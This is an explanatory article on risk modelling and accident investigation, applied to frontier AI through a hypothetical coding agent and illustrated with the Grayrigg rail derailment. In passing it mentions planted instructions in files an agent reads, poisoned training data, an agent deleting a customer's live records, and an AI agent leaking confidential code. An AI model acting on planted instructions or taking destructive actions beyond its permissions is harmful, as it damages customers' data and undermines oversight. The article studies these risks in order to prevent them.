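# Risk modelling before failure and accident analysis after it, for frontier AI

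## What is the difference between a risk model and an accident model?

A risk model is a causal account, made before a system fails, of how harm could occur, with estimates of how likely and how severe it would be. An accident analysis is a reconstruction of why a particular event happened, based on evidence gathered afterwards. Nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry have long relied on both. Developers, regulators and researchers are now trying to apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

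Suppose a company is about to release a coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a customer's machines. Before anything has gone wrong, a team tries to work out how the agent could destroy a customer's data. The agent might mistake the live database for a test copy. An attacker might plant an instruction in a file that the agent reads. A clean-up script might match more folders than its author meant. For each possibility, the team has to judge how often it would arise, whether a permission check or a backup would limit the damage, and how much the customer would lose.

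Four months later, the agent deletes a customer's order records. The investigators already know that this harm is possible, so they work backwards from it, using a log of the agent's commands, the customer's instructions and a configuration file. They find that the command ran against the live database because the file held live credentials, which an engineer had put there during an outage. They also find that nobody had tested the backups since the spring. The investigators now know far more about this route to harm than the earlier team did, but they have learned nothing about the planted instruction.

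### Hazard, scenario, harm and risk

Most of the vocabulary comes from Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the source leads to actual loss. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to everyone, but crossing it in a rowboat is a great risk and crossing it on a large liner is a small one. They write this as risk = hazard / safeguards, and conclude that more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. In the invented case, the hazard is an agent that can run deletion commands with live credentials, and the safeguards are the permission check and the backup.

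*The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health, property, or the environment". A scenario is a specific sequence of events that leads from hazard to harm, beginning with something going wrong and ending in an unwanted consequence. The slides give the example of gas leaking from a flange at a process plant. The detector works and the alarm sounds, but the shutdown system fails to stop the flow, and the gas ignites. The firefighting system puts the fire out within about an hour. Nobody is hurt, but production stops for 20 days. Most of the steps depend on whether a barrier worked, and a different result at any step would have made a different scenario.

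Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what follows if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}, i = 1, 2, …, N

They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because the product doesn't show how likely or how severe an outcome is, and a decision-maker needs to know both. Suppose the agent has a one-in-ten chance of wiping one customer's records and a one-in-100,000 chance of wiping the records of 10,000 customers. The product is 0.1 customers in both cases, yet hardly anyone would treat the two dangers alike. The set of triplets distinguishes them by listing each scenario's probability and consequence separately.

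Interpreting the *p* in the triplet requires distinguishing frequency from probability. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief, a measure of what someone knows. An undeployed agent has no accident record, so the numbers in its risk model are mostly probabilities in this sense, and they depend on what the person assigning them knows. The paper gives the example of a man in Los Angeles who didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox, and so would have said it was perfectly safe to reach inside.

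Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a talk to the Society for Risk Analysis, added a "c" for "complete" to the notation for the set, since an analyst wants all the scenarios, or at least all the important ones. He also advised analysts to begin by writing down a very clear description of the scenario in which everything goes as planned. For the coding agent, this might be that it deletes the test records the customer named and touches nothing else. Each way of going wrong is then a departure from this description.

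### Modelling before, investigating after

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, define risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps that link a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps, in numbers where possible and in rougher categories otherwise. They insist that the two be done together. Estimates made without scenarios tend to cover whatever is easy to measure, and someone choosing between two precautions needs estimates as well as scenarios.

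In their view, much of what AI developers publish falls short of this definition because it measures only what a model can do. A coding agent that scores high on a test of database skills is a more serious hazard, but the test doesn't measure who will give the agent live credentials or whether the backups work. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, makes the same distinction between capabilities, which are sources of risk, and harm, which arises only when capabilities interact with people, targets and defences.

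Harms-Ringdahl (2004), in *Relationships between accident investigations, risk analysis, and safety management*, gives a deliberately simple definition of an accident investigation: "the collection and examination of facts related to an occurred specific event". He prefers "event" to "accident" because it also covers near-accidents and defective safety barriers that have not yet led to an accident. He contrasts this with a fuller definition, in which an investigation establishes the causes and the measures that will prevent a recurrence. The fuller definition describes a successful investigation, while the simpler one also includes the many that collect facts but never establish the cause.

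In safety engineering, "accident model" usually means a theory of how accidents come about, though it sounds like the name for what an investigator produces. Some theories treat an accident as a chain of events, others as a combination of hidden weaknesses or a result of how the whole system behaves. Qureshi (2008), in *A Review of Accident Modelling Approaches for Complex Critical Sociotechnical Systems*, notes that engineers use such models both to assess risk during development and to study accidents afterwards. Every risk model contains an accident model, stated or not, so the proper counterpart of a risk model is the analysis of a single accident.

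*A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (Leveson, 2004) explains that a theory of how accidents happen influences which data investigators collect and which factors they count as causes, and can work as a filter. An investigator who thinks in chains of events will find the deletion command and the misplaced credentials. One who thinks about the organisation will also ask why engineers could put live credentials in that file at all, and who was supposed to notice. If the pre-release team and the investigators share a theory with no place for management pressure, both the risk model and the investigation will leave it out.

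The table sets the two activities side by side.

| | Risk model | Analysis of one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A system that has not yet failed, and its hazards | An event that did happen |
| Direction of inference | Forward from possible causes, or back from an imagined harm | Back from an observed outcome |
| Evidence | Tests, records of earlier incidents, expert judgement | Logs, documents, physical or digital traces, witnesses |
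| Paths covered | Many, each with an estimated likelihood | The one that occurred, sometimes with close variants |
| Stopping point | Analysts run out of ideas or time, or judge the remaining scenarios minor | Investigators reach a cause they can act on, a party to blame, or the limit of their access |
| Product | A set of scenarios with likelihoods and severities | An account of causes, usually with recommendations |
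| Typical error | A missing scenario, or a number with little behind it | Taking one path, or one link in it, for the whole danger |

Risk models and accident models use different kinds of evidence, from different times. Jackson and colleagues sort the inputs to a risk model into experiments, historical records and expert judgement, and find problems with all three. Experiments are better at showing that a capability exists than how likely anyone is to use it. Historical records of incidents often omit what the AI system contributed. Experts struggle to give informed estimates without data from the other two sources.

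An investigator has the advantage of evidence about the event itself, but may be able to obtain only part of it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent used as evidence an inquiry needs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) imagine three parties investigating the same misconduct by a financial agent. The firm that deployed it can read the logs and prompts but cannot inspect the model. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs, so its conclusions are less certain.

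### How far the two overlap

Contrary to the table, Harms-Ringdahl claims that an accident investigation is, by the usual definitions, a type of risk analysis, though organisations treat the two as separate activities. The international standard he cites defines risk analysis as the systematic use of available information to identify hazards and to estimate risk, and facts about a past event are available information. The claim holds up well for identifying hazards, since the deletion of the order records shows that live credentials in a configuration file are dangerous. It holds up less well for estimating risk, because we cannot tell from one deletion how many other customers have the same file or how often an agent would act on it.

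The shared methods are the better evidence for his view. He lists fault trees, event trees and barrier analysis among the techniques that serve both purposes with minor changes. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome and branches back into the combinations of failures that could produce it. For the coding agent, the outcome is permanent loss of data, which happens only if a deletion command reaches the live database and no usable backup exists. The command might come from a misread instruction, a planted instruction or a faulty script. Before release, the team gives each branch a probability. After the accident, the investigators can draw the same tree and cross out the branches they can rule out from the log. In barrier analysis, the team likewise estimates how likely each safeguard is to fail, and the investigators later work out which ones failed.

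Risk analysts almost always apply a recognised method, but accident investigators do so less often, according to a European survey that Harms-Ringdahl cites. He would like each group to draw on the other's work, so that an investigator asks whether an earlier risk analysis covered this type of event and, if not, why. One of his cases suggests how investigations can help risk analysts. An inquiry into an incident at an electricity-distribution company found that many safety functions had failed, and that the weakest belonged to the higher levels of the organisation. The company had reorganised, but its safety instructions still addressed units that no longer existed, so a risk analysis based on them would have modelled the old organisation.

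### Why frontier AI strains both

What risk modelling and accident analysis can achieve depends partly on the kind of uncertainty involved. Some uncertainty is chance variation, such as the roll of a fair die, which no amount of study removes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the die is fair, and study can reduce it. Unbounded uncertainty is harder to deal with because nobody can show that the list of possible failures is complete or name a credible upper limit on the harm. Writers on risk use "deep uncertainty" or "completeness uncertainty" for much the same thing. Frontier AI has a great deal of both epistemic and unbounded uncertainty.

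Frontier AI systems are general purpose, which makes it hard to list what could go wrong. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that safety standards begin from a product's intended use, while a frontier system's capabilities depend on prompts, connected tools and the other software around it. Kaplan's advice to write down the as-planned scenario is easy to follow for a pump, but nobody can write the full plan for a model that will draft contracts, tutor children and administer servers, so the list of possible departures from it has no natural end. Jackson and colleagues say that engineers can clearly specify and bound the failure modes in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace, but cannot do so for frontier AI. The difference is large, but it is one of degree, and they probably overstate how well the older industries can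 bound their failures. Kaplan and Garrick report that critics of the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, the first large risk assessment of nuclear plants, complained that any list of scenarios is finite and reality is not, and Kaplan and Garrick conceded that the critics had a point.

Opaque internals are another reason. Engineers assemble a reactor from parts whose function they know, but training fits billions of numerical values to data. Developers have, as Touzet and colleagues put it, no complete blueprint of the resulting logic. Even after observing a model in the laboratory, they cannot be certain how it will behave elsewhere. This also hinders investigators. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that a model's behaviour may depend on random sampling, on stored documents that have since changed, or on an update the provider made without notice, so replaying the same request may not reproduce the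 failure.

New AI models arrive quickly, and Jackson and colleagues warn that continuous improvement can suddenly shift the probabilities in a risk model. An estimate made for the coding agent in March may be wrong by September because the underlying model has become better at finding credentials that nobody meant it to use. Past accidents also become somewhat less useful as evidence, because the system involved has since changed.

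Developers still have to decide what to release and when. Many have adopted capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which specified safeguards are required. Researchers and some companies are also adapting the safety case from older industries. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and setting.

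## How does an accident investigation reach its findings, and what limits them?

An accident investigation begins when someone decides that an event deserves one. *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (Hollnagel and Speziali, 2008), a survey for the Swedish nuclear regulator, lists the stages of a complete investigation as planning, assigning resources, collecting data, analysing the data for causes, recommending changes, carrying them out and evaluating their effect. Most of the methods surveyed cover the analysis but include little or nothing on the other stages.

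### From the event to the recommendations

On 23 February 2007 an express train derailed near Grayrigg, in north-west England, as it crossed a set of points, the movable rails that switch trains between tracks. All nine vehicles left the rails and eight fell down an embankment. One passenger died and 30 people were seriously injured. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's independent investigator of railway accidents, carried out a full investigation. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) summarises the RAIB's findings and re-analyses them with three accident models.

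A fatal derailment will almost certainly be investigated, but a less serious event may not be. Heinrich, an early writer on industrial accidents, argued in 1929 that studying only the accidents that caused major injuries was misleading, because he had counted 29 minor injuries for every major one. He also introduced a category for events that hurt nobody but could have. If a maintenance crew at Grayrigg had found the damaged points a day earlier, the same failures might have led to a repair and no public report.

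Investigators have to secure evidence early, because crews clear wreckage, computers overwrite logs and witnesses forget. Some evidence has to be analysed before it can support a conclusion, such as a photograph used to measure the spread of wreckage. Investigators also have to check one kind of evidence against another. The maintenance records at Grayrigg showed a completed inspection on 18 February, five days before the derailment, but nobody had inspected the points that day.

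Investigators next build a timeline. At Grayrigg it starts on 1 December 2006, when a supervisor found loose bolts at the points. Staff repaired them overnight on 6–7 January. On 7 January an inspector also found failed fasteners on one of the stretcher bars, which hold the two movable rails the right distance apart, and staff replaced them. Some time in the next five weeks the joint failed again and the bar broke. Staff reported no defects at routine checks on 14, 21 and 28 January and 4 and 11 February. A second bar came away between 11 and 21 February, and the remaining bars failed in the last two days before the accident.

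RAIB concluded that three things had combined to cause the derailment: the failed joint, too wide a gap between a movable rail and the fixed rail beside it, and the missed inspection. Because the joint had failed and the gap was too wide, passing wheels repeatedly struck the movable rail, which broke the other bars. The local track manager had volunteered to combine the routine check with his own inspection, partly because staff were short and partly because a 2005 access policy and short winter days left little time on the track. He forgot to inspect the points, and nobody noticed at a review meeting the next day. RAIB also named "underlying" factors. Network Rail, which manages the track, did not fully understand what maintenance the points needed and had underestimated the risk of their design.

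The recommendations depend on how far along this list the investigators go. Investigators who stop at the forgotten inspection will probably recommend a better checklist, while those who continue to the access policy may recommend more time on the track. The Swedish regulator writes in its foreword to Hollnagel and Speziali's survey that investigating an incident prevents nothing unless an organisation acts on the results.

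### The three families of accident model

Qureshi sorts theories of how accidents happen into sequential, epidemiological and systemic models.

Sequential models describe an accident as a chain of events in a fixed order. The best known is Heinrich's domino theory, in which each event causes the next. An investigator using a sequential model looks for the event that started the chain and for a link that someone could have removed. The physical failure at Grayrigg fits this pattern well. A joint came loose, wheels hit a rail, and more bars broke. Qureshi finds that sequential models work for accidents caused by broken parts or human slips in fairly simple systems. When no part has broken, investigators tend to label whatever is left over "human error", a category Hollnagel has compared to a garbage can.

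Epidemiological models, which date from the 1980s, treat an accident more like an outbreak of disease. Several factors, some visible and some dormant, have to be present in the same place at the same time. In the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, each slice is a defence, such as a procedure or a physical barrier, and each hole is a weakness in it. Harm follows when the holes line up. The investigator therefore looks beyond the last mistake for weaknesses that had existed in the organisation for years. At Grayrigg these included the lack of a clear standard for dealing with loose fasteners.

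Critics, including Leveson and Hollnagel, say that the Swiss cheese model still describes an accident as a chain of events and oversimplifies how parts of a system interact. Others complain that it doesn't explain why the holes line up, or warn that applying it rigidly shifts all the blame from front-line staff to senior managers. Reason and two colleagues replied that the model describes factors from several levels coming together in no fixed sequence, and that Reason never intended it as a detailed method of analysis. The reply is reasonable, but it means investigators need a more specific method built on the model.

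Systemic models start from the behaviour of the whole system. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen saw accidents as a loss of control over a dangerous process. In his account, many people doing their normal work can create the conditions for an accident over a long period, until an ordinary variation in someone's behaviour triggers it. In his AcciMap diagram, an investigator places decisions, conditions and events on six levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom to national government at the top, and links them with arrows.

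Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) also treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold for the system to stay safe, and an accident happens when no person or mechanism enforces it. Every controller, human or automated, needs a model of the process it controls, and a controller with a wrong model may take an unsafe action for an apparently good reason.

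CAST (Causal Analysis based on STAMP) applies this theory in nine steps. The investigator identifies the system and the hazard, then the constraints that should have controlled the hazard, and then the people and equipment that were supposed to enforce those constraints. Next, the investigator examines the events just before the loss and the physical failure itself, works up through the higher levels of control, and assesses how well those levels communicated and how the whole structure had changed over time. The last step is to make recommendations. STPA, a related method, applies the same theory to systems that have not yet failed.

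In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen, and in that sense are normal, in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling. When interactions are complex, parts affect one another in ways that operators can't easily see or understand. Tight coupling means there is little slack, so trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. His main example was the nuclear power plant, particularly the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. An investigator who accepts his argument will ask why the design allowed small failures to combine, as well as which part failed. But the argument doesn't give a rate, so a regulator can't use it alone to judge whether to expect an accident every ten years or every thousand.

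Hollnagel and Speziali use a version of Perrow's scheme to match methods to systems. Their version replaces Perrow's dimension of complex interactions with tractability, meaning how easily someone can describe the system. They recommend STAMP and Hollnagel's own method, FRAM, for systems that are tightly coupled and hard to describe. A simpler method may be enough for an accident involving only one component or subsystem of a nuclear plant, and most incidents that the nuclear industry investigates are of this type.

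### Grayrigg through three models

Underwood and Waterson asked whether the Swiss cheese model was as outdated as its critics claimed. They compared a modified version, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has used since 2002, with AcciMap and STAMP.

Underwood, who did the ATSB analysis, found only a few individual actions that mattered, among them the missed inspection, but many local conditions and weak safeguards. For example, staff had limited time for inspections, and no standard specified whether they could reuse threaded fasteners. He found few organisational influences, but one of them, Network Rail's approach to managing maintenance, had weakened many of the safeguards. The regulator's conduct did not appear to have made a significant difference. The chart had no place for information that managers should have received but didn't, and it did not explain why the organisational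 weaknesses existed.

Waterson's AcciMap showed much the same physical events but made the managers' decisions clearer. Local policies on track access had cut the time for inspections, and decisions higher up in the company about risk assessment and maintenance had affected every level below. Like the ATSB chart, the AcciMap did not show what feedback managers lacked. Waterson also had to leave out the national government level because RAIB's report had no information about it.

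For the STAMP analysis, Underwood defined the hazard as derailment due to failed points and set two constraints, that the components of the points must operate within their design limits and that maintenance must correct any defects. He then asked who was responsible for each constraint and what information they had. He found that maintenance teams had received no training on the correct gap between the rails, and that the signalling system could not detect that the points had failed. The ATSB chart also has an entry for training, so STAMP's advantage was more in showing who controlled whom and what they didn't know than in finding new facts. Underwood could not tell whether changes in Network Rail's structure since 2002 had made an accident more likely, because RAIB's report did not go back far enough. The analysis took about twice as long as either of the others, and its results filled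 several documents, while the others each fitted on one chart.

Underwood and Waterson conclude that all three models cover the whole system, and that the Swiss cheese model remains usable if investigators apply it through a suitable method. Their comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because all three analyses used the same RAIB report and so tested how each model sorts evidence that someone else had already collected. In a live investigation, the model would also influence whom investigators interview and which documents they request. Underwood did two of the three analyses, and the two researchers discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus, which probably made the results more alike. The models may well differ more in practice than this study suggests.

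### What narrows the findings

RAIB concluded that the driver's actions, the condition of the train and the weather had no bearing on the derailment of 23 February 2007. That finding does not show how dangerous these factors are on other days. Systems theorists point out that different starting conditions can lead to the same outcome, and that the same starting conditions can lead to different ones. Underwood and Waterson call it a moot point whether their three models can represent this, since an investigator has to explain one particular set of events. That is reasonable for an investigation, but it means that readers of the RAIB report learn a great deal about one way points can derail a train and very little about the others.

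Even along this one path, the investigators have to decide where to stop. The manager missed the points because he forgot, and he was combining two inspections because time on the track was short. Time was short partly because of the 2005 access policy, which was itself adopted for reasons. Underwood and Waterson note that RAIB would have had to look more widely and further back in time to complete the AcciMap and STAMP analyses. They suggest that RAIB may not have done so because its resources were limited, its own method didn't require the information, or the evidence did not exist, none of which would show that the causes ended where the investigation did.

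Investigators who work for an agency or a client also need to finish soon enough for their advice to be useful. Hollnagel and Speziali list Benner's 1985 criteria for rating the accident models and methods that US government agencies used. One criterion is that the results should identify the necessary controls without further data collection, which is in effect a rule for when to stop investigating. This is practical, but it favours causes that the organisation already knows how to fix.

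An investigator's choice of accident model also affects what they find, which Hollnagel calls the "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find" principle. Someone doing a root cause analysis tends to look for a definite cause, while someone using the Swiss cheese model tends to look for dormant weaknesses. Hollnagel and Speziali argue that finding causes is more a psychological process than a logical one, especially when the cause is "human error", because people have to decide whose action counts as the error. They still want investigators to use a method, because it makes the results depend less on one person's insight. They recommend that investigators know the assumptions behind their method and be willing to change it. This will help with assumptions the investigators can recognise, but will do little about a factor that every available method omits. Hollnagel and Speziali consider such omissions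 a real danger, because they estimate that accident methods typically lag 20 years or more behind the systems they are used to analyse.

An investigator's mandate, access and exposure to legal action can narrow the scope further. Underwood and Waterson describe intense commercial and legal pressure on practitioners to find an explanation, and say that consultants may avoid unfamiliar methods to keep their credibility with clients. Another of Benner's criteria is that the results should satisfy the people who asked for the investigation. That could mean only that the report should answer their questions, but the requirement is awkward if those people contributed to the accident. Organisations also have reason to be careful about what they disclose, because they may be held liable. Network Rail, for example, received the largest fine since the rail regulator was created. RAIB wrote its report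 for a general audience, and Underwood and Waterson could not tell what it had left out to keep the report readable or to protect sensitive personal or commercial information.

An investigation of one accident rarely includes the occasions when the same conditions did no harm. If staff across the network miss 200 inspections of points in a year and one derailment follows, the risk is one derailment for every 200 missed inspections. If they miss 20,000, the risk is a hundred times smaller. The investigation would look the same in both cases, with a missed inspection among the causes. Inspections can also miss faults. Staff reported no defects at Grayrigg on five routine checks in the six weeks before the derailment, though the stretcher bar may already have been failing during some of them. Nuts working loose on the bars were hard to see, so doing the inspection missed on 18 February might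 have helped less than its place among the causes suggests. Precursor analysis, which uses records of incidents that stopped short of an accident, is one way to supply the missing numbers.

### Hindsight

Accident investigators judge the decisions of people who did not know what the outcome would be. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper) describes experiments on how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgement. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group was not told which outcome had occurred, and four other groups were each told that a different one had. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

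The 20 students who did not know the outcome of the war gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while the 20 who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading a false outcome had a similar effect. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave that result a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who knew no outcome. Fischhoff ran six versions of the experiment, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred thought it more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

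Fischhoff also asked the students to rate, on a seven-point scale, how relevant each fact in the passage was to the outcome, and this measurement may matter more to accident investigators. One fact was that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. In one version of the experiment, students who were not told an outcome rated this fact's relevance at 4.28, those told of a British victory at 5.78, and those told of a Gurkha victory at 4.11. An investigator also has to pick the relevant facts out of a large file while already knowing the outcome.

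Fischhoff admitted that some of this might be legitimate learning, since an outcome can teach a reader something about the situation. His next experiment tested whether people notice the change. He gave 80 students the same passages with an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In 13 of 16 cases they still gave the reported outcome a higher probability than students who hadn't been told it. The average difference was 9.2 points, almost as large as before.

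FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat that experiment and two failures. The success was a 2021 study by Chen and colleagues, whose 890 participants showed a moderate average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure dates from 2024 and is described so similarly that it may belong to the same project.

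These failures make the size of the effect uncertain, at least when people read short passages about events that mean nothing to them, but they don't overturn the general finding. *Hindsight Bias* (2012), a review, counts more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, with evidence from several countries and from fields including labour disputes and medical diagnosis. Fischhoff's percentages also can't be applied directly to accident investigators, who have months to work and physical evidence to examine.

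Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether people can correct for hindsight. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who first judged knowing the outcome gave it a 58.85% chance on average. When the experimenters then asked them to judge as if they didn't know it, the average fell to 49.22%, a drop about as large as the usual bias.

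At Grayrigg, a reconstruction of this kind would begin with what the track manager could have known on 18 February. The routine checks had all come back clear since mid-January. A supervisor had found alignment defects on 25 January, but staff had six months to correct them. Nothing in that record indicated that these points were the ones he must not forget. CAST includes this sort of reconstruction, since the investigator has to record both each unsafe decision and its context.

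### What investigators find that nobody had modelled

Despite these limits, investigators find dangers that earlier risk assessments missed. Network Rail's assessment of the risk from its points before the derailment was wrong. RAIB could show this because it had a failed set of points and evidence of how staff had actually maintained them. A better assessment might have included the loose fasteners, but it would have been less likely to list the whole combination of a reused fastener, a badly set gap, a restrictive access policy, a volunteer who forgot and a false entry in the records.

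Some accidents involve almost no technical failure. In April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. Qureshi reports that military and civilian boards investigated with virtually unlimited resources and found no single culprit. The only technical fault that contributed was in the equipment that should have identified the helicopters as friendly. The main reasons were how the command organisation worked and how people used its equipment. A risk analyst checking a list of components that might fail would have had little chance of finding these reasons.

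Accidents have also changed what later analysts look for. Hollnagel and Speziali trace the attention to human factors in risk assessment largely to Three Mile Island, and to organisations and "safety culture" to the Chernobyl accident in 1986. Risk models now include both subjects because investigators could not explain the accidents with the older, purely technical models. The systemic methods came partly from the same experience, and their designers wanted investigators to look beyond operators and broken parts.

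These methods also reduce the problem of studying only one path, because a weakness high in an organisation affects many paths. If Network Rail improves its management of maintenance, it makes other accidents less likely too, including some that have never happened. However, the role of such a weakness in any one accident is harder to prove. RAIB could trace the broken stretcher bars to the derailment through a series of physical steps, but it had to rely much more on judgement to link a style of management to one forgotten inspection. As a result, investigators often have the weakest causal evidence for the findings that would prevent the most accidents.

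## How is a risk model built for a system that has not yet failed?

A team building a risk model for a system that has not yet failed has no accident to investigate, so it has to work out what could happen and then judge how likely it is. Engineers in older industries generate scenarios with fault trees, event trees and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), and AI researchers have begun to adapt all three.

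### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works back from a harm through logical gates. Below an AND gate, every cause has to occur for the event above it to happen. Below an OR gate, one is enough. If the causes are independent of each other, their probabilities combine as follows:

AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In the coding agent example, suppose a customer faces a 1% chance each year that the agent misreads an instruction and deletes live records, a 0.5% chance that a planted instruction causes the deletion, and a 0.5% chance that a faulty script does. The OR gate gives about a 2% annual chance of deletion. If one customer in ten has no usable backup, the AND gate gives a 0.2% annual chance of permanent loss.

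That answer assumes that backup failures are independent of deletions. If the agent's credentials also open the backups, one command can destroy both the data and the backups, and the chance rises towards one in 50. Engineers call this a common cause. Missing it would make the estimate ten times too low, whereas tripling the chance of a misread instruction would only double the estimate.

An event tree runs forward from a trigger and branches wherever a safeguard might work or fail. Suppose that agents mistakenly send 1,000 deletion commands to live databases. A permission check blocks 900 of them. Staff interrupt another 60 after some records have been deleted. The remaining 40 each wipe a database, and backups restore 36 of them. The fault tree would cover only the four permanent losses, but the event tree also shows the 60 partial losses and 36 outages, which customers would notice.

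Both kinds of tree suit systems made of parts with known failure rates, such as a power grid. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI model has no such parts, and that an AI system may fail in a way the diagram doesn't include. The trees remain useful for everything around the AI model, such as permissions and backups. But the analyst can't break an event like "agent misreads an instruction" into smaller ones, and has to estimate its probability some other way.

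### STPA

STPA, like CAST, is based on Leveson's STAMP theory. An analyst using STPA looks for commands that would be dangerous in some circumstances, whether or not any part has broken.

The work has four stages. First, the analyst lists the losses that matter and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands to whom and what feedback comes back. Third, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or ends too soon. Finally, the analyst works out why each of these might happen.

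For the coding agent, one command is the operations team's order to revoke the agent's credentials. The team might never give the order, might give it an hour late, or might give it halfway through a data transfer and leave the records in two places. It might also restore the credentials before anyone has fixed the fault. Asking why the order would come late can reveal causes such as an alert that goes to a mailbox nobody reads at night, even though the alert, the mailbox and the credentials all work as designed.

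Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried STPA on a hypothetical AI company that uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can read confidential code, and the loss he studied was the unauthorised release of that code. Other researchers had already published a safety case sketch for the same situation. Mylius mapped the people, teams and software involved, concentrated on one of 18 hazards, and chose four unsafe commands to develop into full scenarios.

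Mylius found causes well beyond the agent's abilities. Staff might delay shutting the system down because a research deadline was close, and the security team might lack the authority to overrule them. A human reviewer might wrongly approve a piece of work, with nobody giving a second opinion. A software reset might fail because of a bug, and the system might carry on as if the reset had worked because nothing checked the result. Mylius says that frontier AI companies' safety frameworks describe workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method for finding hazards, and he thinks unstructured methods could miss causes like these.

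His study is stronger evidence that STPA is useful than it is for that comparison. The safety case sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team analysed the same company without STPA, so we can't tell how many of these causes an experienced group would have found in a workshop. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found them too. He also cites a pilot at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is encouraging, but the judgement was made after the incidents, so it is open to hindsight bias.

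STPA doesn't produce probabilities. A company that has found 50 unsafe commands can trace each one to the losses it might cause, but it still has to decide which to deal with first.

### From scenarios to numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues propose a fairly simple way of attaching numbers. They adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the method that nuclear and aerospace engineers use to estimate how likely and how severe a sequence of failures would be. Their formula, as quoted by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, has three factors:

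P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

The vertical bar means "given that". If there is a 50% chance that an AI model has some dangerous ability, a 10% chance that someone misuses that ability if the model has it, and a 2% chance that the misuse leads to harm, the probability of harm by this route is 0.1%. Once tests have confirmed the ability, the first probability becomes 100% and the result doubles to 0.2%. The remaining uncertainty is about what people will do and how well defences will work.

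Wisakanto and colleagues want assessors to place each estimate in a broad band, such as between one in 100 and one in 1,000, because data on new or rare events can't support a precise figure. This is sensible, but multiplying the estimates widens the uncertainty. If the band for each of the three factors covers a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues estimate each step of a scenario separately. They combine three established techniques: structured expert elicitation, Monte Carlo simulation and Bayesian networks. Most of the team works at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management.

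In structured expert elicitation, specialists estimate quantities that nobody has measured. The team uses a protocol called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first estimate alone, then discuss their estimates as a group, and then revise them in private before the organisers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the two limits. The protocol's designers chose these four questions to reduce overconfidence.

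In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each input at random from the range the experts gave, calculates the result, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. The simulation also often shows that the mean differs from the best guess. For example, if the number of attacks in a year could range from 100 to 600, with 200 the most likely, the curve that the SaferAI team uses for such quantities has a mean of (100 + 4 × 200 + 600) / 6 = 250, because the range extends further above the best guess than below it.

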